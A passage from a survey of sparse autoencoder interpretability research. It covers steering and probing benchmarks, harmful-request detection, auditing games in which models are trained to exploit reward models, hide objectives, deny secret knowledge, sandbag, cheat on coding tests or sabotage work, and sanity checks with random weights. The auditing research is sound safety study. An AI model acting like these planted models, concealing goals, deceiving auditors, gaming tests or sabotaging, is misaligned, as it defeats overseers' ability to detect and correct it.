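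Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to account for most of the improvement. Randomly chosen latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench. But the comparison with LoRA is loose, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAEs on forum tags. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, which suggests the tags' concepts are easier to steer towards. Jørgensen and Hansen used more responses per concept than AxBench did when selecting the best strength for each latent.

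Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that latents with higher interpretability scores tended to steer somewhat better, especially in SAEs with a low L0. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally well. This weakens the case for choosing a very sparse SAE for steering, though they tested only two layers of one model.

It is still difficult to choose good latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour was not the best strategy, and that other latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe could steer about as well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, in a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of latents that failed to respond even at the highest strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36.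 An SAE's steering score can therefore depend as much on the layer and the selection method as on its training.

### DeepMind's probes for harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained and released many of the SAEs in these studies. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users who ask a chat model for something harmful. They wanted a task that other people cared about and they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They also expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, since a probe using a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on spurious correlations in its training data.

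The team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in it or ignore it. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters.

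| Probe | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit the data | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Fitted the data | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data improved the probes but closed only about half the gap. SAE probes with several latents worked well on data like their training set but did worse on unfamiliar data, where the linear probe remained almost perfect. The team had expected the shortfall to be on familiar data instead.

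Part of the problem was that the SAE failed to reconstruct some information. Linear probes trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower in AUROC than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. When the SAEs were trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar data was still 0.039. Reconstruction error is averaged over a large body of text, so it would not show that an SAE had lost information needed for this task.

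The SAEs did help the team clean up the training data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the two training collections, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned some of the same clues and done worse on unfamiliar data, so its near-perfect score partly depends on the SAEs.

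Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least in the short term. They based the decision on several studies, including AxBench and the 113-dataset study, and said their own result alone would not have been enough. They still planned to use SAEs as one tool among many. They recommended that anyone still developing SAEs spend less effort on the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction and more on fixing known faults, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

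They were less sure what the result meant about SAEs as descriptions of the model. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor sparse probe. Or the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. It may also represent accidental clues as clearly as real signs of harm, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents wouldn't stop it from relying on those clues. Better training could help with missing or distorted directions, but not if the concept itself is complicated. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

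### Looking for concepts nobody has specified

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that they all come from one kind of task. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher names a concept in advance and tests whether a method can detect or produce it. Many methods do this well, and an SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. They think SAEs are better suited to finding relevant concepts that a researcher has not thought of.

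The main example Peng and colleagues give is a study by Movva and colleagues of why some news headlines attract more readers. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

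In a second example, Anthropic researchers used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. At the end of a line finishing with "grab it", they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that ended the next line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further interventions supported the idea. A probe for "rabbit" could have detected the same thing, but only if someone had already thought to look for that word.

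Researchers can also catch mistakes more easily when they use an SAE to find hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. If an SAE leads a researcher to the hypothesis that headlines about protests do well, the researcher can test it by labelling the headlines directly. The hypothesis may be true even if the latent misses half of the protest headlines, but a detector that relied on the latent would miss those headlines.

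This explains many of the results, but discovery tasks need strong baselines too. Looking for errors in a dataset is a form of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases where an SAE helped. One latent seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and it often conflicted with labels that turned out to be doubtful. Another latent, which fired on punctuation, could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop.

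The researchers later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression too. For the second, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But by then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show they would have noticed the problem without the SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have found their question-mark problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves. An SAE also splits a difference into many latents, whereas a linear probe's single direction may combine several causes. On the CoLA sentences with doubtful labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

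Peng and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs can be useful for known concepts, and they cite Arad and colleagues' steering results as a sign of progress. Their argument gives researchers a reason to test SAEs on discovery, but it doesn't yet help them choose between training methods. To choose, researchers would need to run the same search with several SAEs trained with different methods and count how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up. They could do this by auditing a model for a hidden behaviour, since the person who trained the behaviour into the model knows the answer.

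### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had turned the approach behind its SAE tests into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems that the team considers important for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for a larger goal. For example, detecting harmful requests can stand in for monitoring dangerous behaviour. The post also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only when these fail.

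The argument for this policy starts with the lack of known answers to test against. Smith and colleagues had already written that it was unclear whether models contain a single true set of concepts. If models don't, no score can measure whether a method has found the true features. Many important goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, may also require only an approximate understanding. Smith and colleagues also argued that if SAEs are going to be useful for such ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was not possible before.

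In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda described Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods for studying how this ability affected its behaviour. A researcher who had tried only the complex methods would not have known that they were unnecessary.

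Critics object to both the timescale of these tests and what they measure. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs would prove useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict this before developing their theories. If understanding a model works the same way, an SAE's failure to beat a linear probe today is weak evidence about what the research could lead to. This is a fair objection to abandoning a whole line of research after a few tests, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between two SAEs now, because it gives no way to tell which is closer to a breakthrough.

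*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and task performance end up prioritizing the performance score. Its example is systems that turn activations into written explanations. The thoughts these systems report may be invented, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of the same problem, in which highlighting punctuation improved people's decisions without revealing anything about how the system worked.

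Prompting had the best steering score in AxBench, so it is the right choice for making a model talk about bridges, and an SAE that can't compete has little practical value for that job. But adding an instruction to a prompt reveals nothing about which activations represent bridges, so prompting is not a relevant baseline for studying how the model represents them. Difference-in-means is a more informative comparison, although even a direction that steers well may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

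*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's change of direction but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. This could happen to the output score, which is higher for latents that make particular words more likely. AxBench gives higher scores to responses that include a concept, which a model can often do by using the right words. Training SAEs to do well on both might produce many latents that insert words and fewer that represent more abstract properties, such as whether a statement is true. Testing each SAE on tasks that were not used to design it would help reveal this.

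Smith and colleagues found it hard to know how much to conclude from any one task, because a success or failure may come from how well the task happens to suit SAEs. They still consider downstream tasks one of the better sources of evidence, and they based their decision on how rarely SAEs had beaten strong baselines across many studies.

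## Finding a behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model

Researchers can test whether a tool helps people discover things by having one team train a hidden behaviour into a model and another team look for it. The first team knows the correct answer, and the task is realistic because developers want to find a model's unwanted behaviours before they release it.

### Trojans in image classifiers

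*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests interpretability methods on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers planted 12 trojans, which are learned links between a trigger and a wrong answer, by altering a small share of the network's training data. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, four were changes to the style of the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For one of these objects, a fork, the researchers relabelled training photographs that happened to contain one as cicadas.

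They then tested nine tools that generate images meant to show what makes the network choose a class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool raised the average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. Some tools generated images that strongly activated single neurons inside the network. These helped less than images that activated the output neuron for the wrong class, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once.

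Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network. This test was easier because the images already contained the trigger, but most of the tools still had trouble outperforming a program that simply highlights edges.

The participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list, which someone auditing a real model would not have. Casper and colleagues also warn that training tends to make planted links unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than real faults.

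### The hidden-objective game

In their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked teams to find a model's hidden objective without giving them a list of possibilities. They had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Developers train reward models on human ratings and use them to score a chat model's answers during training. The scores contain systematic errors, so a chat model can earn high scores for answers that people don't want. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

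Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a copy that anyone can study. *When are concealment features learned* describes its training, which starts from the open model Llama 3.3 70B and has three stages:

1. The model trains on invented documents that describe the errors of reward models.
2. It learns to exploit these errors through preference optimisation, which rewards it for favouring some answers over others.
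3. It learns to resist questions about its objective.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped. Auditors also differ in skill, and they can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing the people with an agent, a language model that can use tools. The agent starts afresh each time, so researchers can run the same game as often as they like.

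Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the objective 13% of the time. It often settled on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it.

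Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, interpretability evidence led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Peng and colleagues proposed using SAEs in the same way, to generate hypotheses.

The search probably worked well partly because the training that planted the behaviour included documents about the errors the model exploited. If a model picked up a habit by accident, there might be no such documents. A search would then be less useful, and evidence from inside the model might matter more. But the same documents may also have made the objective easier to see in the activations.

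### AuditBench

Tests on a single hidden objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. All are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious. Others, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

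The researchers trained four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They trained the demonstration models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the document models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. To discourage confessions, they trained all four models on answers with the confession edited out, and for two of the four they also penalised the original confessions. The penalty made the models less likely to confess.

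The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. In each set-up, the researchers ran 16 investigations of every model, for a total of 896.

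Three of the tools sample from the model in unusual ways. Text completion gives the model the start of a document instead of a chat message. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling fixes the first few words of its answer. The agent could write prompts for these tools itself or use batch versions, which had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results. The table shows success rates over all 56 models.

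| What the agent had besides chat | Needs access to activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Any of the three, by hand | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from an automated test program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

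Five tools used the model's internals. Two steered its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The third used an SAE. The fourth was the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an earlier layer. The fifth was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The next table shows the average change in success rate with these tools, compared with chat alone.

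| How the behaviour was planted | Confessions edited out | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | About the same | 3.8 points lower |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best. The SAE gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. For comparison, text completion in batches found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on document models, even when the researchers had penalised confessions. On demonstration models trained with the penalty, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

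The SAE did help in one case, though other tools helped more. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. On the document version with edited confessions, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with the batch versions of prefilling and text completion.

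The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. The SAE tool always returned the same report, based on the model's activations for 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't ask about anything else. A behaviour that depends on the subject of the conversation might not show up in those activations. The batch tools accepted a hint from the agent and wrote new prompts around it. They also did much of the agent's work, and their output didn't count towards its 25,000-token limit. The results are strong evidence against giving an agent a fixed list of latents, but weaker evidence against letting it use an SAE interactively.

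### Secrets that a model uses but denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts instead of habits. They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to decode it.
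- One gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, to a man) but claims not to know the user's gender.

A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange with the trained model and the output of one tool. Random guessing would get the user's gender right half the time.

An SAE can produce hundreds of active latents, so the researchers had to decide which ones to show. They scored each latent $f$ by

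$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average strength on selected tokens of the prompt and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which it fires. A latent with an average strength of 2 that fires on one token in 1,000 scores about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). A latent with an average strength of 5 that fires on half of all tokens scores only about 3.5. This favours latents that are specific to the situation.

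On ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for health advice, both the SAE and the logit lens improved the guesses in most settings. When the researchers repeated the test with activations from the original model, which had no secret, the improvement disappeared, except for a small one on the Base64 task, which the original model could already partly do. This control shows that the useful information came from the planted secret rather than the guesser's general knowledge.

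When a prompt asked for the secret directly, the tools with access to the model's internals still helped with the Base64 instruction and the user's gender, but not with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret, which leaves little to find in the activations. Prefilling and user sampling worked much better, revealing the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, but nearly every method failed on the secret word.

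The guesser also did better with lists of words associated with the activations or latents than with written descriptions of the latents. For secrets as simple as "gold" or "female", a relevant word is more direct evidence than a broad description. The advantage might not hold for a secret that takes a sentence to explain.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Training a behaviour into a model deliberately may leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three families almost entirely on data related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and tools with access to the models' internals worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The advantage shrank when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, so the earlier results alone would have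 led readers to overestimate what these tools can do.

Methods that need no internal access can also benefit from such traces. Some AuditBench models were trained on documents as raw text, and raw text completion was the best way to expose them. Another group was trained to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. When user sampling made these models write the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in their training conversations. In both cases, the tool may have worked by getting the model to repeat its training material. A habit that emerged gradually, from data that never described it, might not show up this way.

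Training a behaviour into a model can also add behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models would finish an answer and then write the user's reply. They traced this to mistakes in the training data, corrected them, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Without these corrections, an agent might have spent its time investigating a fault in the benchmark.

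A model may also represent a planted behaviour differently from a natural one. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, reports that some techniques seemed to work better on planted models that had a concept of themselves as sandbagging. The paper notes that a real sandbagging model might have no such concept. In that case, an SAE latent for "deliberately failing" would expose the planted model but miss the real one.

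A possible remedy is to let the behaviour develop in a way that could happen in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies models that learn to exploit flaws in how their training tasks are scored and then start to misbehave more widely. It argues that a test model and a real one that acquire a behaviour through similar training should have roughly similar representations. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer less certain, because researchers who let a behaviour develop instead of planting a specific one must first work out what the model has learned.

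Nobody knows which kind of model with a planted behaviour is most like a future model with a real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds. In their own tests, whether access to a model's internals helped or hurt on average depended on how they had trained the model.

### Crediting the tool or the investigator

Text completion scored no better than chat alone when the agent used it by hand, but the same underlying method scored 58% when a second language model wrote the prompts. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used text completion by hand, it never did, so a low score for a tool may mean that the investigator didn't use it.

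An investigator can also have good evidence and fail to infer the behaviour from it, which is much harder than recognising that the evidence fits a behaviour already known. Some AuditBench models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The SAE surfaced a useful clue, latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

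Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. When the agent could read conversations from an automated test program, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran two simpler tests to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of its user. In one, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour without talking to the target. In the other, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The second test measures what information a tool provides, but a tool could do well on it and still be of little use to an investigator who doesn't know the answer. Tools that did well in these two tests didn't always help the agent.

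People might use the same tools differently than agents do. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so it draws no confident conclusions about which tools would help human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

A test of Anthropic's pre-release audit shows how much the investigator can matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and summarised the results. A researcher who didn't know which versions were which then had two hours to study the reports and conversations,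 and classified all five correctly.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This test measured what a person added to an audit of behaviour, not what an SAE would have added. An audit of a real new model couldn't measure even that, because nobody would know how many problems the auditors had missed.

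### Using planted behaviours to compare SAEs

AuditBench and the study of secret knowledge both used SAEs that other groups had released, and neither compared ways of training an SAE. Cywiński and colleagues could find a public SAE for only one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. That model is about 35 times the size of Gemma-2-2B, and researchers would have to train dozens of SAEs on it to compare SAEBench's seven designs at several values of L0.

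They would also be looking for a small effect. If adding an SAE barely changes the agent's success rate, replacing that SAE with a somewhat better one will probably change the rate even less. With 896 runs per tool and a success rate of about 35%, two equally good tools could differ by 4.5 percentage points by chance, even if every run were independent. The runs cover only 14 behaviours, so they aren't independent, and the uncertainty about how a tool would do on new behaviours is larger.

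The final score also depends on several steps that come after the SAE. In AuditBench, a language model discarded latents that seemed to concern only grammar or formatting, then tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The researchers chose the cutoff for the second step by trying 11 values with one SAE. A new SAE would need descriptions of its latents and might work best with a different cutoff, so a lower score could come from the descriptions or the cutoff rather than the SAE's training.

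Finding a behaviour is also a forgiving test of a dictionary, because a latent that fails to activate on many relevant texts can still lead an investigator to ask the right question. Two SAEs with very different absorption scores might therefore give equally useful hints.

If the later training that adds a behaviour also creates a new direction in the activations, an SAE trained on the original model may have no latent for that direction, even if the SAE is well trained. Training SAEs on activations from the modified model could fix this, but doing so for each of 56 modified models would take many times more compute.

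A smaller comparison looks feasible. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, and training new SAEs on these would take less compute. Two of the secret-keeping families use Gemma 2 9B, and Google DeepMind has released SAEs of several widths for Gemma models. Researchers could keep the layer, descriptions, filters and investigator the same and change one thing about the SAE at a time. The simpler tests of a tool's output could narrow down the candidate SAEs, but the final comparison would still need full investigations, because better evidence doesn't always lead an agent to a better guess.

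## Controls with random weights and random features

Passing a test is weak evidence if a method that has learned nothing can also pass it, so Cywiński and colleagues repeated their test on a model that had no secret. Other researchers have run similar controls by giving a network, or the SAE itself, random weights. If a score barely falls under such a control, it can't be measuring much of what training added.

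### Random weights in image classifiers

The best-known control of this kind tests saliency maps, which mark the pixels said to matter most to an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map can help people debug a network only if it depends on the network's weights, because the weights hold what the network has learned. For example, if a network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a map of its sensitivity to each input shows $w_1$ and $w_2$, so changing the weights changes the map.

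In one test, researchers randomised the weights of real classifiers, either progressively through the whole network or in one layer at a time, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data, although these methods had done well on other measures. A map that any network would produce is useless as an explanation, even if it looks convincing because it traces the outline of a bird.

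Later work questioned how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it, so the maps of a trained and a random network may look alike. The researchers put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network and passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Researchers testing SAEs face the same questions about what exactly the control has made random and whether the test could have detected the difference.

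### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
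| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training |
| Noise control | The input: a trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears |

They scored 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance also did not clearly separate the trained and random versions in many settings. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, whose researchers could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by its description scores.

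A random network can score well because its activations still contain information about the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$. This changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an SAE can still find them. If every "bank" enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "bank", and a language model can describe it correctly. The noise control prevents this by giving "bank" a different vector each time. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can also make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

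The latents from trained and random models still differed in the range of tokens they fired on. The researchers measured this as the entropy of each latent's firing over different tokens, which is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, so their latents remained detectors for one or a few tokens. Training had produced more abstract latents, but the description score did not reflect this. Entropy alone does not measure quality, however, because it was also consistently high for the noise control.

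Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. They recommend routinely running a random-network baseline and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

In board games, by contrast, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues' SAEs scored far better on trained networks than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements, such as uncommon words, often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. The tests also differed, because a latent can get a good description by detecting one word, but the network has to combine many earlier moves to work out what is on a square. Random-network controls therefore cast the most doubt on tests that a word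 detector can pass.

### Freezing part of the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model as it is and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | The encoder, which decides when each latent fires and how strongly |
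| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to | The firing thresholds and the directions |

Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. They report that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), one-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72) and a version of RAVEL's causal editing test (0.73 against 0.72).

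These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

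The frozen decoder came close on one-latent probing but was far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The researchers sampled the frozen decoder's directions to vary in the same ways as real activations. With uniformly random directions, the probing score was 0.67.

The soft-frozen decoder again scored close to the trained SAE on descriptions. The test used 50 passages where the latent fired and 50 where it didn't, so an easy baseline can't explain scores near 0.9. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. A few of these had surprisingly good descriptions, such as "names of sports teams".

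"Matched" is therefore too strong a word for much of the data. Korznikov and colleagues trained three copies of each SAE, and the fully trained ones had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three copies, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equal.

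### What the frozen versions can still learn

Description scores and probing depend only on when the latents fire and how strongly, which the encoder determines. In two of the three baselines, the encoder trains freely on 500 million tokens. As a control, Chanin's 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents of a trained SAE. Each latent then adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction but still fires exactly as before, so a score based only on firing can't change.

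The frozen encoder is thus the fairest control for descriptions and probing. Its probing score of 0.64 is close to the 65% that Karvonen and colleagues got in SAEBench from single entries of the activation, as expected, since a random direction is no more likely than a single entry to match a concept. The trained SAE scored 8 points higher, a modest but real gain.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction of length one can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still gain a component of 0.6 in a completely new direction:

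$$d = 0.8\,d_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,f, \qquad 0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$$

If $f$ is one of the model's features and is perpendicular to the starting direction, the latent ends up at a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would usually have a cosine below 0.1. Training can therefore bring a soft-frozen latent much closer to a feature than chance would.

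Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that this baseline must succeed without learning meaningful directions. But the calculation only rules out latents that point exactly along the feature. A cosine of 0.6 is still possible, and may be enough to change the model's answer about a city. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, which they consider largely stable.

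Korznikov and colleagues repeated the causal editing test on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3-8B. Every SAE at these layers, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as an edit that changes nothing. The baselines matched the trained SAEs there only because none of them could do the task. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE could do it, the fully frozen versions were clearly worse. Even there, the test uses labelled examples to learn which latents to swap, so that selection accounts for some of the success.

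### Recovering 7–9% of synthetic features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the closest latent.

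When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. Explained variance rose to 71%. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common.

The February 2026 preprint reported this as a failure of SAEs in general. The ICML 2026 version reports that three of the four designs, all except TopK, recovered 7–9% of the features. The preprint concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", while the later version concludes that current metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the later conclusion much better.

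The recovery rate of 7–9% is hard to compare with the best F1 of 0.88 in SynthSAEBench because the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Features present at once | 20 | 34 |
| How often the rarest features fire | About 3 times in a million | 5 times in 10,000 |
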